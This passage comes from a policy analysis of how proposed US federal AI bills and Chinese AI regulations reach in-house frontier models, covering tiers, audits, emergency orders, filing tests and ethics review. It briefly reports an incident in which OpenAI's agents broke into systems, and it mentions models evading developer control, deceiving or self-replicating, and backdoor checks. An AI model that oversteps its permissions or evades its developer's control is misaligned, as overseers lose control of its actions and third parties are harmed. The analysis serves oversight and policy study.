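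None of these commitments depends on a model's release. A safety team could start monitoring a model on the first day staff use it, so the accord could cover more of a model's life than the executive order does. But the published commitments do not mention in-house use, and they let each company decide what its team and auditor examine. A company could meet every deadline even if it hired an auditor on 31 December and received the first findings in 2028.

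Illinois's annual audits start a year later but are stricter, because the state can seek a penalty from a company that doesn't comply. The accord's main advantage is speed, since six large developers should have auditors before Illinois's law comes into force. The accord will probably have little effect on the developers' pace of work, because each company sets its own standards and can change them.

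### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed federal proposal for in-house models is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released with four colleagues on 4 June. Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress, according to the LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

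The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold and most of the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Size test, over the past 36 months | Main duties that reach in-house models |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
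| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework; annual audit; registration; summaries of in-house risk every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

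A developer must meet both size tests to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that raised billions from investors, sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a framework, an audit or summaries of in-house risk. California's law has a similar gap because it identifies large developers by revenue alone.

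In its framework, a large developer would have to explain how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides "whether to internally utilize" a model. The bill omits California's word "extensively", so a company could not avoid this clause by arguing that its staff use a model only lightly. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. These requirements would give developers less freedom than state law does, but each company would still identify its own risk thresholds.

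The bill defines an incident much more broadly than California's SB 53 does. It covers loss of control and the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents would therefore probably have been reportable within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 would probably have covered it only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that agents that pursued an assigned task too aggressively never left its control.

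The penalties also grow faster than the states'. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so publishing a framework 30 days late could cost $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opted in would have the same powers and would receive developers' reports. The bill has no whistleblower protection, which weakens in-house oversight because employees are often the only people who see a model used in-house misbehave.

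### Assessors for the largest developers

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. Its assessments would explicitly cover risks from in-house use. It would be entitled to access unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not edit the findings first.

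These rules would also reduce the problem of fixed checks that Kwon and Casper described. If new information or a change in the model undermines an earlier finding, the assessor has seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

The assessor applies a looser standard than these powers suggest. Safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an in-house model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. If the company expects the model to bring $10 billion in benefits, its safeguards pass easily, though many people would want the risk reduced anyway. The bill does not restrict which benefits count, so a developer could bring the race objection into the safety assessment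 by counting the value of staying ahead of China.

The assessor can recommend corrections, and the company has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill penalises a company that fails to respond, but it does not plainly require the company to carry out the recommendations, and much would depend on the Under Secretary's later rules. The assessor's independence is also a concern because the company hires it. Licensing rules on conflicts of interest and funding are meant to address this, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an assessor whose independence is compromised. An assessor would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its own wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity would make firms more willing to take on the work but weaken one reason to do it carefully.

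### Orders to stop in-house use

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, which none of the three states can do. The model would have to present an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is present or impending.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The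 Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

The longest halt without a renewal is 45 + 90 = 135 days, or about four and a half months. If an order stopped the leading American developer's best model for that long and Chinese developers lost no time, an eight-month lead would shrink to three and a half months. But such orders should be rare because the threshold is high. Even if a developer had a one in ten chance each year of receiving a 135-day order, the average delay would be 13.5 days a year. The Secretary must also lift an order once the danger has passed, and the company could keep using its other models.

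Under one clause, a suspension order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. This stops a company from evading an order by copying the model's abilities into a successor. It could also freeze the successor that the in-house model was helping to create, which would make a halt more disruptive for a company that uses AI to build AI. Krishnan's argument about compounding delays is strongest in that case.

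Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that the Act itself was unconstitutional, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. ARI's blueprint gives judges a much larger role, since its emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. Breaking an order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

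The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's emergency orders. The administration could still use export controls for other reasons, so the clause might not have prevented the action against Anthropic in June. But the Commerce Department would have had to either state a different reason or follow a procedure with a written basis, a hearing and an expiry date. A developer that fears delay might well prefer that procedure to the current arrangement.

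### The November revision, SAFE AI and MONITOR

The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of its targets. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's November revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and neither do the two other major bills. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, but Trahan has said they are still talking.

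On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. All three bills would create a regulator within the Commerce Department.

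| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government standards, with tests before in-house use or release | A developer needs approval before it releases a model |
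| Government can block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | Yes | No |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The MONITOR Act is the strictest of the three on release, but its approval requirement applies late in a model's life. A company could use a model for months to write code and train its successor before it had to apply for a licence. The requirement may also give the company a reason to delay applying, since it could benefit from the model in-house in the meantime.

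The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with government staff testing a model before the company used it internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an in-house system broke into another company's computers, its developer would have to pay for the damage even if no regulator had found a violation. The sponsors describe the bill as a minimum that states may add to (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

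Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim reads these powers as enough for CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

Of the measures before Congress, the race objection applies most strongly to this one, because a limit on growth is meant to slow developers, while most oversight slows them only as a side effect. If CAISI made every American developer halve its rate of progress for a year, the six-month delay would cut an eight-month lead to two months, assuming Chinese developers carried on as before. CAISI might never set a limit that strict, or any limit at all. A limit on capabilities would also be hard to enforce,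 because researchers disagree about how to measure them. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but better algorithms would let developers make progress within it.

Most of the bill's measures would also start only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim considers its biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The FRONTIER Act's system of assessors, at least in the July text, would take about as long. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor.

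### Evaluators inside the companies

Government evaluators are one version of an idea that gained support during the autumn: placing independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (13 September 2026), Senator Schiff called such monitors "one of the most promising suggestions" and argued that Congress should require them everywhere. They would work alongside the staff, see how they use a model and report the risks.

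Embedded monitors would suit in-house models better than periodic audits do. A company may connect a system to new tools and remove a safeguard in the same week, and someone on site has a fair chance of noticing both, while a yearly auditor sees only what remains in the records. The main danger is that monitors who work with a company's engineers every day come to share their outlook, especially if the company pays them. The SAFE AI Act avoids the payment problem by using government staff, but the government would have to recruit people whom the companies also want to hire.

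Anthropic's draft bill uses a lighter arrangement. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been circulating the confidential draft among lawmakers, and a company spokesperson confirmed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

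Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Because the power covers use as well as release, it could presumably apply to an in-house model. The FRONTIER Act's list of risks also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The draft would also override some state laws.

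Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The first criticism is well founded, at least on the list of risks. The second partly applies to the July FRONTIER text as well, since that bill would also confine the government to one procedure for catastrophic risks. Anthropic replies that the draft reflects proposals it had been making publicly since June.

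### Prospects after the midterms

None of these bills was close to becoming law in early December. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Senate was no further along. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Kennedy's bill or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

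The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Hashim and colleagues, Democrats will control the new Congress. That control should help Schiff, Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer get hearings and votes, and it would end Mike Johnson's control of the House agenda.

President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters need either his agreement or many Republican votes. Of the three bills that would create a Commerce Department regulator, only the SAFE AI Act now has sponsors from both parties, and only one of those sponsors is a Republican. The earlier version of the FRONTIER Act had more Republican sponsors, but it overrode state laws. A Senate negotiating draft in September also overrode state laws, and it combined a duty of care for AI companies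 with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republicans may again ask for a clause overriding state laws in return for their votes. If they get it, the final law could do less about in-house models than Illinois's law already does.

### Could the FRONTIER Act reach a Chinese developer?

The race objection would be much weaker if American law bound Chinese developers too. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has started to train a frontier model. In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese company that had crossed the 10^26 threshold would therefore seem to qualify if it sold subscriptions or paid access to its model to American customers, wherever it had its offices, but would not if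 it sold only in China.

Frontier developers in the lowest tier have few duties, however. Most duties concerning in-house models begin at the next tier, which requires at least $1 billion of AI spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". American chips that a Chinese company imports would probably count towards this sum, but its spending on Chinese salaries and electricity probably would not. A Chinese developer could therefore spend several billion dollars and remain in the lowest tier. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a Chinese company that matched American models with a smaller training run would stay outside the law altogether.

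The definition of a model is a bigger obstacle. The bill covers a model only if a company makes it available or uses it in interstate or foreign commerce. A model that engineers in Beijing use only to write code in-house does not obviously meet that test, even if the same company sells an older model in California. The government could argue that the in-house model is part of foreign commerce because it helps to build a product for Americans. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* makes that argument difficult. The court held that American statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly provides for it, and that a general reference to foreign commerce is not enough.

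On the most likely reading, the bill would cover a Chinese company's public model in the United States but not its in-house models. Congress could change this by stating that the in-house duties apply to any developer that sells in the American market, wherever the work takes place. To enforce such a rule, assessors would need Beijing's permission to enter laboratories in China and question staff there. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

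The United States has more power over Chinese companies' American business. It could seize money that American customers owe them, or act against the firms that distribute their products. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act also binds anyone who knows of it and joins in the activity it forbids, which could include an American cloud company hosting a Chinese model. Congress used a similar method against TikTok in 2024, threatening app stores and hosting companies with penalties for carrying the app. This method works less well against a model whose weights are already public, because an order cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

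Losing American customers would cost a Chinese developer revenue, and perhaps some research funding. Its engineers could still use its newest model inside the company, with whatever permissions they liked. Only Chinese law, the Chinese state or the company itself could effectively limit that use.

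## China's rules for public AI services and their exemption for in-house use

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to services offered to the public. It expressly exempts research and in-house use, so a Chinese developer has no duties under it for a model that only its own staff use. Before a public launch, regulators test the model themselves and can keep it offline, a power that none of the three American state laws creates. The race objection therefore depends partly on whether these release controls also slow earlier work on the models.

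### What the Interim Measures cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other government bodies in July 2023. Article 2 of the Chinese text (国家网信办, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Its third paragraph exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without providing such a service to the public there.

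段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue in *平衡与发展* that the exemption covers any development or use that does not itself serve the public. The exemption's literal wording describes organisations rather than models, so someone could argue that Alibaba, which offers a public chatbot, has lost the exemption for everything else it does. The lawyers' reading is better because the first paragraph of Article 2 covers only public services, so an in-house model would fall outside the Measures even without the exemption.

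The CAC's first draft, which it published alone on 11 April 2023, covered the research, development and use of generative AI products to serve the public, according to a line-by-line comparison, 汉坤律师事务所's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). A company might therefore have had duties while it was still building a chatbot. The final text dropped research and development from the scope and added the exemption. The words "to the public" were already in the April draft, although The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats them as the important addition.

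The reasons for the change were mainly economic. Han Kun's lawyers write that the drafters took up public comments, and that the new scope greatly reduced the compliance burden at the research stage and reassured companies that wanted to use AI in their own offices. The China Project says the new scope reflects an expectation that organisations would use generative AI widely, which treating in-house tools like public ones would only have hindered. It adds that the planning commission and the science ministry had joined the drafting, and expects the science ministry to act as a counterweight to the CAC, whose sole concern is security and control of information. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* linked the rules to Beijing's wish to revive a slow economy after its long crackdown on technology companies. Chinese ministries thus accepted a version of the argument that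 American opponents of regulation make.

The final text also softened the draft's penalties by removing fines and the power to terminate a service, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators first tell a provider to correct the problem, and order it to suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious.

### How a service gets through filing

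Article 17 requires providers to file a generative AI service with the cyberspace regulator before offering it to the public if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice this covers all the usual chatbots and image generators, though the phrase suggests social media, and it applies whether people use them through a chat window or a programming interface, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. For the piece, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024.

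Companies usually go through two procedures. The first, algorithm filing, dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after launch. Some lawyers considered it largely a formality. For public-facing generative AI, the authorities then start a second, much harder procedure, which takes place before launch. The company submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own safety assessment.

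The current national standard for the assessment, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. Under it, the company writes at least 2,000 questions that might draw a harmful answer, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and updates all three sets every month. The company then samples the results and the training data.

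| What the assessment checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions that might draw harmful content | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, read by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
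| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

A model that gave 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 would still pass. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but companies treat it as a minimum. NetEase, which sells compliance services, told developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a 97% refusal rate because provincial regulators often ask for more than the standard does, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the draft version.

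The provincial cyberspace office then gets test accounts and tests the model before release, or has an outside agency do so. If the results are poor, the company fine-tunes the model and submits it again. Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has described it as mere registration with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, and so does an early enforcement case. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, another Han Kun note (解 and 赵, 2023), reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store told developers it was removing nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the required licence.

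The CAC does not publish how long its reviews take or how many companies give up. A company never fails outright, because it can always adjust its model and try again, but this can take a long time. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot gives a rough idea of the wait in the first year. Baidu unveiled it in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, although part of the delay came from waiting for the Measures themselves.

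Filing has since become routine. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed it, according to the 20 November notice from the regulator (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 apps that call an already filed model, through a simpler procedure. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, against 446 in all of 2025. The pace has risen further since the summer, with 124 in July and August, according to *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), and 133 in September and October, or about two a day.

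### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including terrorism, pornography, harmful false information, and inciting subversion or separatism. Nine concern discrimination. Another twelve cover commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals, such as defamation or invasion of privacy. The last two concern wrong or useless answers in sensitive services like medicine and finance.

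The testing focuses most on political and social content. The questions a model must refuse need to cover only the first 17 risks. Each of those risks also needs at least 50 of the general test questions, while each of the others needs at least 20. The questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by having its chatbot avoid every question about China.

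None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. A model that could break into computers, copy itself to another server or help a biologist make a pathogen would pass if its answers to the company's questions were acceptable. Some questions about terrorism may touch on weapons, but they test the model's willingness to help rather than its ability. The standard also does not require testers to try hard to get around refusals. The CAC does not publish its own tests, which might go further, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the priority.

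A few of the standard's clauses are more relevant to the dangers of in-house AI. A provider must regularly inspect its model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. It must also audit the code it uses for development and keep its training systems separate from the systems that serve users. These are sensible defences against tampering and theft, but the standard does not mention models that evade their developer's control.

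In February 2024, TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an earlier version of the 2025 standard. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also named malware and biological and chemical weapons, but included no tests for any of these risks. The 2025 standard omits the passage. Where Chinese policy addresses such dangers, it does so mainly outside the filing process, through instruments such as ethics review, guidelines on AI agents and safety frameworks.

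### Five cases at the edge of Article 2

The Measures exempt a coding assistant that only the developer's staff use, whatever its abilities and permissions. The exemption applies even if the assistant can start training runs on the company's servers, whereas California would expect a large developer to explain how it manages the catastrophic risk from using the same tool. The Measures do not define "the public", so it is less certain that the exemption covers tools used by contractors or the staff of sister companies, but a company that gives accounts only to people working for it has a strong argument for exemption.

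A model that helps to train its successor is also exempt, as research, but its output may not be. If the company later offers the successor to the public, the standard treats "self-produced" data as training data that the company collected itself, and this probably covers text the older model wrote for the successor to learn from. The company would then need to record where that text came from, filter it and include it in the samples. These steps would catch banned content, but they would not show that the older model had chosen the experiments, written the training code or graded the results. The audit of development code might reveal a security flaw the older model had introduced. If the successor also stays in-house, none of these checks applies.

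A pilot with one business partner is harder to classify. Under the text of Article 2, the partner's employees are not the public, so the pilot needs no filing. But industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers. Separate rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated media, have since January 2023 also required companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service to file their algorithms if the service could sway public opinion, according to a third Han Kun note, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Baidu has made one filing for its Ernie consumer app and another for its business products. If the partner's own customers start using the model, the service is public, and the simpler local registration is available only if the developer has filed the model.

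Posting a model's weights for anyone to download is the least settled of the five. The Measures regulate services that generate content, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. The standard defines a provider as one that offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", and the "etc." could be stretched to cover a download. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Measures for giving open-source developers no specific guidance. On the natural reading, whoever runs the weights as a public service in China must file. Under the 2024 document, providers were to build only on foundation models that had already been filed, which would have put indirect pressure on developers, but the current standard omits that clause too.

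The Measures do not cover a service sold only abroad, because Article 2 concerns services to the public in mainland China. Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan count as outside the mainland for this purpose. It is less clear whether the Measures apply if the company does nothing to stop people on the mainland from signing up. If a Chinese developer had customers only in the United States, the Measures would not cover the model its engineers use in Beijing, and the FRONTIER Act most likely would not either.

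### Whether a gate at release slows earlier work

A company files at the end of a model's development but has to prepare from the beginning, and most of the work concerns training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the developer must check a sample, and it cannot use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check again after collection, then filter everything that remains. If it uses foreign data, it must balance them with Chinese data. A separate standard, drafted as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, covers the data for those two stages in more detail. China finalised it in April 2025, according to the draft's translators.

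Few companies could afford to train separate large models for their staff and the public, so these choices affect the model both groups use. The standard also applies its 90% pass mark to the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company therefore can't rely on a filter between the model and the user, and has to change the model through training. As a result, staff may be using a model trained in part to refuse political questions.

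Developers have complained about these rules. In April 2024 Alibaba asked regulators to avoid excessive control over training data, leave room for technological development, and put more of the restrictions on what models say. The CAC seems to have accepted some of the criticism. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and cut companies' costs. Delays also hurt companies. Bit Wise suggests that some may launch overseas first while they wait, which brings in revenue but leaves them without Chinese users in the meantime.

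The exemption itself is evidence on the other side, because nothing in the Measures stops engineers from using a model while the regulator tests it. If the review takes four months, customers in China wait that long, but the company's researchers can use the model throughout to write code and prepare its successor. In the arithmetic of the race objection, the review adds four months to *c* for products and almost nothing for research. It also extends the period in which the regulator's testers are the only outsiders who can examine the model. Some models never undergo this review. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 large models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to put them online.

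The data rules may also be weaker than they look. Developers may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but nearly all do the testing themselves. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing data and respecting copyright are hard to enforce, and a Beijing technology worker writing as L-Squared argues that companies can use forbidden data and hide it. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how enforceable its stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies and how quickly they replace their models. A company must repeat its assessment after an "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important", so a developer that changes its model every week has some freedom to decide which changes require a new assessment.

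Data filtering could more plausibly slow research, since it happens before the model exists and the exemption does not help a company that intends to launch. But the filters mostly remove political, pornographic or discriminatory text, which probably matters little for programming and mathematics, the skills a company most needs in a model that helps build the next one. A developer can also keep a copy of the model from before its political fine-tuning for its own researchers to use. Alibaba's complaint is good evidence that the data rules burden developers, though a company asking for lighter rules has a reason to exaggerate. At release, China's filing rules constrain developers more than American state law does, but they probably take little time away from in-house research.

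## Chinese instruments that reach AI development itself

The Interim Measures exempt in-house models, but other Chinese rules do not. Since 2023 China has required ethics review of some scientific and technical work, and in 2026 ten government departments issued a version specifically for AI. This version applies while a company is still developing a model, even if the public will never use it. Enforceable duties on developers are limited, however, because the ethics rules leave most decisions to a committee inside the company, and most of the other Chinese texts on dangerous AI are guidance.

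### How guidance becomes binding

China has no single AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes three layers of rules. The top layer is statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The second is administrative measures, which the CAC and other departments issue and which bind the companies they cover. The third is technical standards. Mandatory national standards, marked GB, have legal force in their field. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, do not, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with a binding rule.

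Guidance falls outside these layers. It includes the "opinions" in which ministries announce a policy direction, and the frameworks and practice guides of TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists those frameworks and guides as non-mandatory.

A non-binding text can gain force when a regulator applies it in deciding whether to give a company something it needs, as provincial offices do with the GB/T standard for filing. The government can also later turn it into a rule. For example, TC260 adopted a practice guide on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023, and labelling measures from the CAC and three other bodies took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory standard on the technical details.

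### Ethics review of AI projects

China's general measures on science and technology ethics review date from 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments later issued a version for AI, which The Legal 500 dates to March 2026 and the ministry announced on 3 April. English-language coverage understates its force. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls it a "trial guideline", but the document's Chinese title uses the word for administrative measures, and most of its provisions are duties.

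Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the measures in full. They cover AI research, technological development "and other activities" in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They set no computation or revenue threshold and do not exempt in-house work. Training a new frontier model is clearly technological development. Engineers' daily use of a finished model is less clearly covered, unless it is part of a project to build the next one. A developer could also argue that its project poses none of the listed risks, and the company would be the first to judge that.

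The head of a project applies to the company's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and includes an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the review meeting, and the committee must include experts in technology, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. For minor risks, two members can handle the review. After approval, the committee normally reviews the project again within 12 months and can suspend or terminate it.

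Some of the committee's questions suit in-house AI agents well. It must consider whether users can control and intervene in the system, whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies, and whether someone can trace what happened from the logs. But the measures set no pass marks and do not require tests for dangerous capabilities, so a committee could approve a model even if no one has tested whether it can break into computers.

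Three kinds of project also need a second review, by experts whom a local or central government department convenes:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

The clause on public opinion could cover almost any large language model. The clause on autonomous systems seems aimed at driverless cars and medical equipment, although an in-house agent that starts its own training runs is also highly autonomous.

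Under Article 26, a project may skip the expert review if it already goes through a procedure such as generative AI filing and that procedure covers ethics. The ministry's explanation of the measures presents this as a way to reduce companies' compliance burden. On paper, the exemption means an in-house model can face a stricter ethics review than a public chatbot. The chatbot can avoid the outside experts because the CAC will test it, mainly for content, while a model that never leaves the company has no filing to rely on and must go to the experts if it falls within the three categories.

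The table uses the five earlier questions to show how much these measures differ from guidance, here the latest version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

| Question | AI ethics review measures (2026) | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a model before release? | Yes, if the project may pose ethical risks | Yes, it has guidelines on research and development |
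| What triggers the duty? | A new project; then a change in its risks, or the next periodic review | Nothing, because it creates no duties |
| Who sees what? | The committee sees the full plan. A government platform receives details of projects that need expert review and annual reports | It envisages self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks by regulators |
| Who can stop the work? | The company's committee or its service centre, which must take account of the government's experts in the listed cases | Nobody |
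| What follows a breach? | Penalties under other laws | Nothing |

Unlike the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the measures require approval of a project on ethical grounds. If the committee and the experts each took their full 30 days, a listed project would wait 60 days, adding up to two months to *c* in the arithmetic of the race objection. The real delay is probably much shorter, because a company's committee can meet as soon as the application arrives and a developer can plan its next model while it waits. The measures require the company to protect the committee's independence, but the members depend on the company and would be under heavy pressure if they repeatedly blocked its most important project.

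Enforcement is the weakest part of the measures. They contain no fines of their own and refer to the penalties in four other laws and "other relevant" rules, without specifying which penalty applies to a company that skips a review. Companies with public products have a more practical reason to comply, since they must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, according to Geopolitechs. A company that only uses its models in-house does not face that check. The clearest public sign of the measures in use is a pilot programme that MIIT announced in May 2026 to work out how to carry out the reviews. It begins in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

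### Three versions of the Safety Governance Framework

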